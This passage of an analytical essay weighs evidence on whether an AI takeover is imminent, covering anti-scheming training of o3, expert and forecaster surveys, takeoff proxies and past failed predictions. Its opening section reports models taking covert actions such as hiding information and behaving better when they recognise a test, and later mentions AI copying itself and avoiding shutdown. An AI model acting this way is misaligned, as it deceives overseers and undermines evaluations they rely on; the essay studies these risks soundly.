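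OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, tried a more direct method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained o3 to consider rules against covert behaviour before acting. In 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

Results like these are more likely if developers can correct alignment failures than if they can't, so they count against the claim, but how strongly depends on why the rate fell. After the training, o3 recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore be absent in real use. An unfriendly superintelligence would also behave well in any test it recognised, so good test results become weaker evidence as models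 get better at recognising tests.

Barnett and colleagues argue that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released each model, observed its problems and corrected them in later versions. They expect the same process to work for more powerful AI, since there will be many systems between those that are harmless and those that could take over the world. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reply that methods for controlling AI have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to resist correction, and that nobody can test them under that condition beforehand.

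A sudden takeoff would strengthen the case that a superintelligence would be unfriendly. OpenAI had seven years between GPT-1 and GPT-5 to correct its models' behavior, and a takeoff of a few months would allow far fewer rounds of correction unless AI systems also sped up safety research.

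## What experts and forecasters expect, and how they make takeoff claims testable

The number of chances developers get to correct a dangerous AI depends on when it arrives and how fast it improves. Experts disagree about both, and rewording a question can shift their answers by decades.

### Dates for human-level AI

Most surveys ask about AI that matches or surpasses people, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

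The round of April and May 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes, used a strict definition of AGI. A commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. The overall chance of AGI by 2039 is then roughly

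0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

and the chance within three years must be lower still. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

On a separate LEAP question more closely related to superintelligence, experts gave an average chance of 11% that by 2040 AI will have had an impact comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 8.5%.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, gives the results. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues, received replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. The researchers' combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That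 date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. The table shows its July 2026 medians beside those of the two surveys.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
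|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier definition | One AI passes a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder definition | One AI passes a two-hour conversation test and harder exams, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
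| AI Impacts | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. At least one of the dates must be badly wrong as a summary of what researchers believe. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. It was even larger in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116.

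Even with a fixed definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the year when the chance will reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing effects can shift the date by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a median. For the 2023 survey, with tasks and occupations combined, the range runs from a 20% chance by 2048 to 80% by 2103.

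In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them thought AGI already exists, under a definition that requires only matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 6% thought superintelligence exists. The poll was small and its sample may not be representative, but it shows that a headline about "AGI" means little unless it gives the definition.

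### Do researchers expect an explosion?

AI Impacts has also asked what would happen after machines surpass people at every task. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 50% chance within thirty years. In 2022 the thirty-year figure rose to 60%. These answers favour a takeoff lasting decades over a sudden one, though they predate nearly all the evidence about AI doing AI research.

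The same surveys also asked about the argument that a feedback loop could cause an intelligence explosion, with technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2022, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The same people can hold both views, since technology could speed up tenfold before any AI is vastly better than people at everything. The even chance is therefore not their probability of a sudden takeoff.

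For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about the reasoning behind their views. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and the group included seven people from leading AI companies, four who had left one, and nine academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews contained doubts about explosive growth, mostly because of limits on computing power, data or the ability to come up with good ideas.

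Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Participants offered several explanations. Company researchers see new systems early and have watched past objections fail. But people who already believe in rapid progress also tend to join these companies, which need to impress investors. In universities, scepticism is part of the culture, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot.

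Outsiders should give company researchers' expectation of an intelligence explosion a lot of weight if it comes only from what they see at work, but much less if they joined because they already expected one. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the interviews can't separate them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations.

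### Probabilities of disaster

AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability of future AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The question sets no deadline and doesn't mention a sudden takeoff. The median answer in the latest survey was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

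Researchers' answers changed less than the median's doubling from 5% to 10% suggests, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median might have stayed at 5% if two researchers in every hundred had answered a little lower. The spread is more informative than the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

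Survey results depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the question before the event began. Portfolio reports that in a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That result is compatible with a median of 10%, because someone can take a small chance of extinction seriously and still worry more about disinformation.

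LEAP asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers from May and June 2026 for two scenarios:

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
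| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert thinks a catastrophe by 2030 is improbable even if AI overtakes the best people by then. This is one of the few survey results that bear directly on an imminent disaster, and it is evidence against the claim if the panel can be trusted. However, an AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, at least at first.

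Well-known researchers have given higher figures. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several estimates that circulated afterwards, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) adds Geoffrey Hinton's response. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his estimate in a series of interviews, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. Irving (2026) gave the highest recent estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

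| Person | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | Human extinction | None given | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
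| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than people | None given | About 50% |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |

The people on this list spoke up during a public alarm, and those who put the risk near zero had less reason to announce a number. The interview series with Nanda describes its own sample as unrepresentative. Most of the figures also have no deadline, so they could be right even if nothing happens for fifty years.

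Christiano's warning deserves more attention because he gave a timeframe and had long expected a relatively gradual takeoff. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI standards for the US government under two administrations, as the OpenAI Foundation noted when he joined its board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI could fully automate AI research in several months to several years. He thought the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented. He expected this to lead to superintelligence, and he expected people to permanently lose control of it unless alignment becomes more robust.

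His two figures imply that the risk grows. If the first year passes safely, the chance of disaster in the following two is

1 − 0.85/0.96 ≈ 11.5%

or about 6% a year, compared with 4% in the first. He called the numbers a way of stating his subjective beliefs, and said that he had no model that produces precise or stable estimates. His argument for an explosion rests on the same uncertain evidence about returns and computing power as the mathematical models, so his forecast shouldn't count as a separate confirmation of them. His change of view is more informative, because someone who had expected a gradual takeoff was less likely to reach this conclusion whatever the evidence.

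### Why nobody can score a takeover forecast

The title of Irving's essay says that the answers will come too late. Suppose that a sceptic gives a 0.1% chance that people lose control of AI by September 2029, while Christiano gives 15%. If it happens, the result favours Christiano by a likelihood ratio of 150, but by then nobody can use the information to prevent it. If it doesn't happen, the ratio in favour of the sceptic is only

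0.999/0.85 ≈ 1.18

Three years without a takeover would therefore barely reduce a reasonable person's confidence in Christiano relative to the sceptic. Forecasters normally build a reputation over hundreds of questions, but each gets at most one chance to be right about a takeover.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on near-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the same for people who expect AGI before 2030 and people who expect it later. Because these records don't settle whose takeoff forecasts are more reliable, researchers have looked for other ways to make claims about takeoff testable.

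### Measurable proxies

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate, so anyone could check for it in ordinary economic statistics.

An accelerating economy can pass this test. Suppose output is proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of years left until the curve becomes infinite. Output doubles each time s halves:

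- The four-year doubling runs from s = 8 to s = 4.
- The one-year doubling runs from s = 2 to s = 1.

The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling starts, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. If the economy instead grew at its usual rate until it doubled within a single year, the takeoff would be fast.

The test would give some warning of a slow takeoff but none of a fast one, because in a fast takeoff the four-year doubling never comes. It also measures the economy instead of AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that an AI could become powerful enough to take over before it had much effect on output. For example, a company could go from human-level AI to superintelligence in six months while the rest of the economy was still learning to use the previous model.

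The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed suggested signs that would appear within AI research itself. In eight of the interviews, they mentioned coding ability. One professor would be impressed by an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Another participant named a time horizon of 40 hours, which he thought was about five doublings away. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached roughly 40 hours a year later, but steady progress would also have produced that result.

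One interviewee, a forecasting researcher, saw a general problem with such thresholds: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it stands for. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep an AI capable of research for internal use, in which case outsiders might not learn that it had crossed a threshold.

### Conditional questions

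Forecasters can also make conditional forecasts, as LEAP's panel did for slow and rapid AI progress. A reader who disagrees with the panel about how fast AI will improve can still use its estimates of the danger. The experts tie that danger to the speed of progress and consider a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow.

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) applied this method to AI research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, given several hypothetical developments. They wanted to learn what people would conclude from test results that don't exist yet. Two experts who agree on what a result would mean can settle part of their dispute by waiting for it, but more measurement may not help if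 they disagree about what it would mean.

We can check only part of a conditional forecast against what happens. If AI progress by 2030 is slow, we will never learn whether 1% was a good estimate of the chance of catastrophe under rapid progress. Even for the scenario that does occur, the absence of a catastrophe would tell us little about whether 1% was right, because a catastrophe would also be unlikely if the true probability were 0.1% or 10%.

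### Predicting other forecasters

Ezra Karger and colleagues developed a method called reciprocal scoring for questions that may never be resolved. Two groups of skilled forecasters work on the same question without seeing each other's answers, and each person is rewarded for coming close to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to look hard for the truth should do the same, because the truth is the most obvious answer for both groups to converge on. On questions whose answers later became known, the method produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

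The method can reward a shared mistake. If everyone in both groups gives takeover a probability of 0.1%, they all get perfect scores, even if a better-informed person would say 10%. The method also discourages people from using private knowledge. To score well, a company researcher who has seen an alarming result should ignore it, because the other group hasn't seen it. Since company researchers and academics differ so much, the makeup of the groups could largely determine the answer.

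LEAP uses a related idea when it lets the future panel decide whether AGI exists. Such questions can easily confuse people, as an early one about scenarios shows. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match at the end of 2030, but the Institute presented the answers as probabilities of each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this was a mistake even if every panellist reasoned perfectly.

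For example, imagine a panellist who gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She thinks that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 5% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The average share she should expect is

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 5% = 27.5%

But the most likely share is 5%, because rapid progress probably won't happen. She could honestly give either figure, but neither is her probability of 30%. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but said the problem didn't affect its main findings. The critic recommends asking for the probability of each scenario instead. That is clearer, but it would leave the panel with no rule for scoring the answers.

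### The bet between Yudkowsky and Caplan

Bets give people a reason to be honest, but nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan solved this in 2017 by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay $100 upfront. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

The terms seem to imply a probability of 50%. If p is the chance that the world ends in time, Yudkowsky receives $100 and expects to pay $200 × (1 − p), and the two are equal when p is one half. But he gets the money 13 years before he has to repay it. If he prefers money now to money later at a rate of d per year, the break-even point is

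200 × (1 − p) = 100 × (1 + d)¹³

p is about 35% if d is 2%, but close to zero if d is 5.5%, because $100 growing at 5.5% a year becomes $200 in 13 years anyway.

The bet is effectively a loan to Yudkowsky at 5.5% above inflation, which he need not repay if the world ends. That exemption is worth less than it appears, since he wouldn't have to repay a bank in that case either. If a bank would lend to him at a lower rate, he should borrow from the bank instead, however likely he thinks doom is. Similarly, if Caplan would otherwise have saved his $100 until 2030, the bet is a better investment than a bond paying 1% above inflation, as long as he trusts Yudkowsky to repay him. Both investments would be worthless if the world ended, so the probability of doom doesn't affect which one is better.

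We can therefore infer a probability from the terms only if each man compares the bet with spending the money now. Even then, the terms only set a limit. With d at 2%, Yudkowsky gains at any probability above 35%, so he could believe 40% or 95%. The stake is also too small to be a serious test of belief, and if it were large enough, the person who expected doom might not still have the money to repay it.

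### Searching for early indicators

People who disagree about a distant event may also disagree about something that will happen soon. To find such near-term disagreements, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions, and the researchers estimated how much people would learn from each answer about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

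An indicator is informative if it would change a forecaster's estimate. The estimates have to be consistent with each other:

estimate today = P(indicator occurs) × estimate if it occurs + P(it doesn't) × estimate if it doesn't

For an indicator to bring two people's views closer together, they usually also have to disagree about how likely it is to occur. For example, a worried forecaster might give it an 80% chance and a sceptic 10%.

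| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe today | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| If the indicator occurs | 22% | 5.5% | 16.5 |
| If it doesn't | 12% | 0.5% | 11.5 |

The gap narrows in both cases because one of the two forecasters will be surprised. If they gave the indicator the same probability, the average gap afterwards would still be 19 points, as long as the worried forecaster remained the more worried one. Near-term questions to which both sides give the same probability therefore can't be expected to bring their forecasts closer together, however important the answers are.

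*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the most thorough search of this kind, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents design a test together. Eleven participants were experts on AI who were concerned about it, and the other eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

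The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's final figure was still more than 150 times as high as the sceptics'.

One of the best indicators they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. On average, learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point. So even a well-chosen test that gives its result years before any catastrophe would leave nearly all of the disagreement unresolved.

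Ignorance of each other's arguments explains little of this disagreement, because the participants had spent a long time on them. Both groups also expected very powerful AI within the century. They differed more in their general view of the world. The sceptics thought that drastic change usually takes longer than people expect and that extraordinary claims need very strong evidence, while the concerned group thought that the arrival of something more capable than people was itself a reason to expect drastic change. The Institute also asked about bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, counting a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of such an outcome, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

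## How earlier predictions turned out

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise thought that drastic change usually takes longer than people expect. The history of AI partly supports them, because for decades well-known researchers predicted human-level machines far too early. But since about 2020, forecasters and sceptics have repeatedly predicted that new AI abilities would arrive later than they did.

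### A date for infinite population

The most precise of the early predictions wasn't about AI. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

N is the number of people, and τ (tau) is the number of years left until the population becomes infinite. The best fit put that date at 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Crowding slows growth in most species, but people can communicate and cooperate, so the three researchers guessed that a larger human population would grow faster. On their curve, the growth rate is roughly 1/τ, or 1.5% a year in 1960 and 3% in 1993.

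The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by only about 7%, and for a while it also predicted well. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the curve did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. For 1993 it gives 5.6 billion people, almost exactly right. The real population then fell behind the curve, which gives 29 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion people.

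The growth rate had stopped rising much earlier, a sign that the prediction might fail. In UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after von Foerster's paper came out. Growth was then about 2% a year, faster than his curve required, so the population took another thirty years to drop below the curve.

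Von Foerster and colleagues made their prediction conditional on population growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. They also recommended roughly halving the birth rate, which is now slightly below half its 1960 level. Their margin of 5.5 years allowed for errors in fitting the curve, but not for the possibility that population growth would stop following the curve. Forecasts that extend a trend in AI to a date often also fail to allow for the trend changing.

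Li and colleagues point out that hyperbolic growth has since returned as a hypothesis about software. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) explains that more people produced more technology, which supported more people, until population growth slowed and broke the loop. AI could restore the loop, because money could buy AI systems that do research. The failure of the 1960 prediction is therefore good evidence that a feedback loop can stop without warning when one part of it changes. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI systems doesn't depend on the human birth rate.

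### Human-level machines within a generation

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this prediction, because Simon also said humans would keep an advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But Simon meant a comparative advantage, which determines which jobs employers find worth automating. He still thought machines would be technically able to do all of this work, and he was wrong. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer,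 IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

I. J. Good's forecasts are closer to the present claim because he expected an intelligence explosion. In 1962 he guessed that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

Some of the most extreme quotations from this period are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations.

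Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first two groups predicted it too early, but the third could still be right.

Prominent researchers have made similar mistakes more recently. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists ten years later.

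### Armstrong and Sotala's sample

People tend to remember the most embarrassing predictions, so a systematic sample is better evidence. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint if the prediction gave a range.

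The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures. They also tested and rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

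Their finding about experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. The column that they had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, for example. Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and three other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

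| Predictor | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, but the difference is as hard to explain as the one between company researchers and academics today. The sample is also small and narrow. According to Muehlhauser, three groups account for about 70% of the individual forecasts in one version of the collection: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of 1990s futurists, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts suspects that published predictions are biased toward early dates, because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

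The more basic flaw in counting failures is that, until human-level AI exists, every prediction whose date has passed must be wrong, and nobody can show that a predicted date was too late. The same was true of predictions about aeroplanes before 1903. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901 he had expected human flight to take another fifty years. The 15 failures in the sample also concern the same event, so they are closer to one observation than to fifteen.

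Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the faulty column. Research on expert judgement finds that people predict well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Human-level AI can arrive only once, and most forecasters never get any feedback. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) reasonably concludes that forecasters should be more uncertain about every kind of AI prediction, including confident predictions that nothing will happen.

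### Forecasts that AI overtook

Tests of AI give forecasters the feedback that they lack on human-level AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and experts about near-term progress as well as extinction. The Institute's later assessment of near-term accuracy gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI systems achieved by mid-2025:

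| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four tests, the superforecasters by more. A realistic likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is 3 or 4, about what the Olympiad gives by itself. Multiplying the four ratios between the columns would give about 65, but that assumes the results are independent, and the same rapid improvement in language models explains all four. Both groups expected too much of climate technologies such as green hydrogen, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not overall.

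The Olympiad, a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school students, also came up in the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In forecasts published in early 2022, Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

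Taking the figures as exactly 8% and 16%, the result favours Yudkowsky by a ratio of 2. If no system had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only

0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1

A ratio of 2 would turn even odds between the two men into a 67% chance that Yudkowsky had the better model of AI progress. However, both thought the result unlikely. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved it. The forecast could not distinguish a sudden takeoff from steady progress faster than Christiano expected, since either could produce a gold medal by 2025.

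Some sceptics made claims about language models that were specific enough to check. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, such models were answering questions like this correctly.

In a public letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander accuses him of making this mistake three times. Alexander says that in 2019, around the time of OpenAI's GPT-2, Pinker thought AI was unlikely to become more intelligent. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at problems such as adding one trophy to two others on a table, but GPT-4 could solve that problem. In 2023 he noted that current models couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would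 improve exponentially.

Alexander's summary may not be entirely fair, because he is Pinker's opponent in a heated argument. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a milder account of that year's discussion. He recalls that Pinker, Gary Marcus and two others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

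Alexander concludes that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop at any particular point, such as just below human level. The last seven years support him, but they don't show that the trend will continue far beyond human level, and Alexander expects it to level off eventually.

Improvements in AI models also leave some of the sceptics' objections unanswered. In 2023 Pinker called discussions of AI doom "unmoored from" psychology, evolutionary biology and the history of technology, and complained that they pile one dubious assumption on another. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the passage. He was objecting to a chain of reasoning, so higher test scores cannot refute the objection.

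A sceptic can also be right about current methods and still underestimate what comes next. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later, a program beat him. But Muehlhauser read the report half a century later and found its criticisms of 1960s AI impressive and largely correct.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

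Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* included dated numerical predictions from its first year onwards. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. Across measures that included benchmark scores, time horizons and the finances of the leading AI company, actual progress had averaged very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The group judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace.

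At 65% of the scenario's pace, events it placed two years after its publication would take about three years. The forecasters were therefore too early, though by much less than Simon or Good. They were also predicting only months ahead, which is far easier than predicting 2025 from 2022.

The group that wrote the scenario also chose the measures and decided which descriptions had come true. An outside grader might have been stricter, especially about the descriptions. The result also depends on when the predictions were graded, since the 80% time horizon almost caught up with the scenario a few months later. None of the graded predictions concerned the takeoff, which the scenario places in 2027, so a good grade for 2025 is evidence only that the group can forecast ordinary AI progress.

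### The record of doom prophecies

In 1960, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* described von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction". People now say much the same about those who warn of an AI takeover, and UA.News repeats the observation that no prediction of the end of the world has ever come true. The argument has some force. Earlier prophets were often just as confident, so confidence doesn't indicate whether a warning is correct.

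The base rate depends on which prophecies one counts. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next prophecy a 0.1% chance of coming true if one counts a thousand failed religious, astrological and scientific prophecies, but a 14% chance if one counts only five failed modern scares.

*On AI Doom*, an online essay, goes through five such scares and finds that in most of them, experts never predicted extinction. Biologists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed it under safety rules the following year. Physicists never seriously believed that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. People feared that the millennium bug would cause society to collapse, not that it would cause human extinction, and climate scientists don't expect global warming to turn Earth into Venus. Only nuclear weapons closely match today's fears about AI. After one failed prediction,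 Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance that the next will come true, but one case is too few for a useful estimate, and the figure mostly reflects the rule's unrealistic starting assumption.

Some predictions also failed because people acted on them. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion fixing the Y2K bug, which would otherwise have broken many systems. Decades of diplomacy made nuclear war less likely. These cases are false alarms in a simple count, although the preparations were worthwhile.

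The record of extinction prophecies is also subject to a selection effect. If one had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so any society that can look back on such prophecies will find that all of them were wrong, whether extinction is common or rare.

Suppose the annual chance of extinction since 1945 has been either 0.1% or 5%. The chance of surviving 81 years is 92% in the first case and 1.6% in the second, so survival seems to favour the lower risk by a ratio of almost 60 to 1. But only survivors can examine the record, and they would see a record of survival in both cases. If we take this into account, the ratio falls to 1 to 1.

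The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that survival can still be evidence about past danger. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, the people alive in 1945 could have died in a nuclear war, and their survival is some evidence that the danger was not extremely high. The selection effect also can't explain the failure of predictions about disasters that would have left witnesses. If computers had failed everywhere in January 2000, plenty of people would have survived to report it.

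Near-misses and partial catastrophes are more informative because people survive to count them. *On AI Doom* gives the example of Covid. Experts had warned for decades that a serious pandemic was likely, yet in 2019 the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks in stock against an estimated need of 3.5 billion. The essay also notes that the world came close to nuclear war a couple of times. If, to use invented odds, there were two such occasions and each had a 20% chance of ending in war, the expected number of wars since 1945 is

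2 × 0.20 = 0.4

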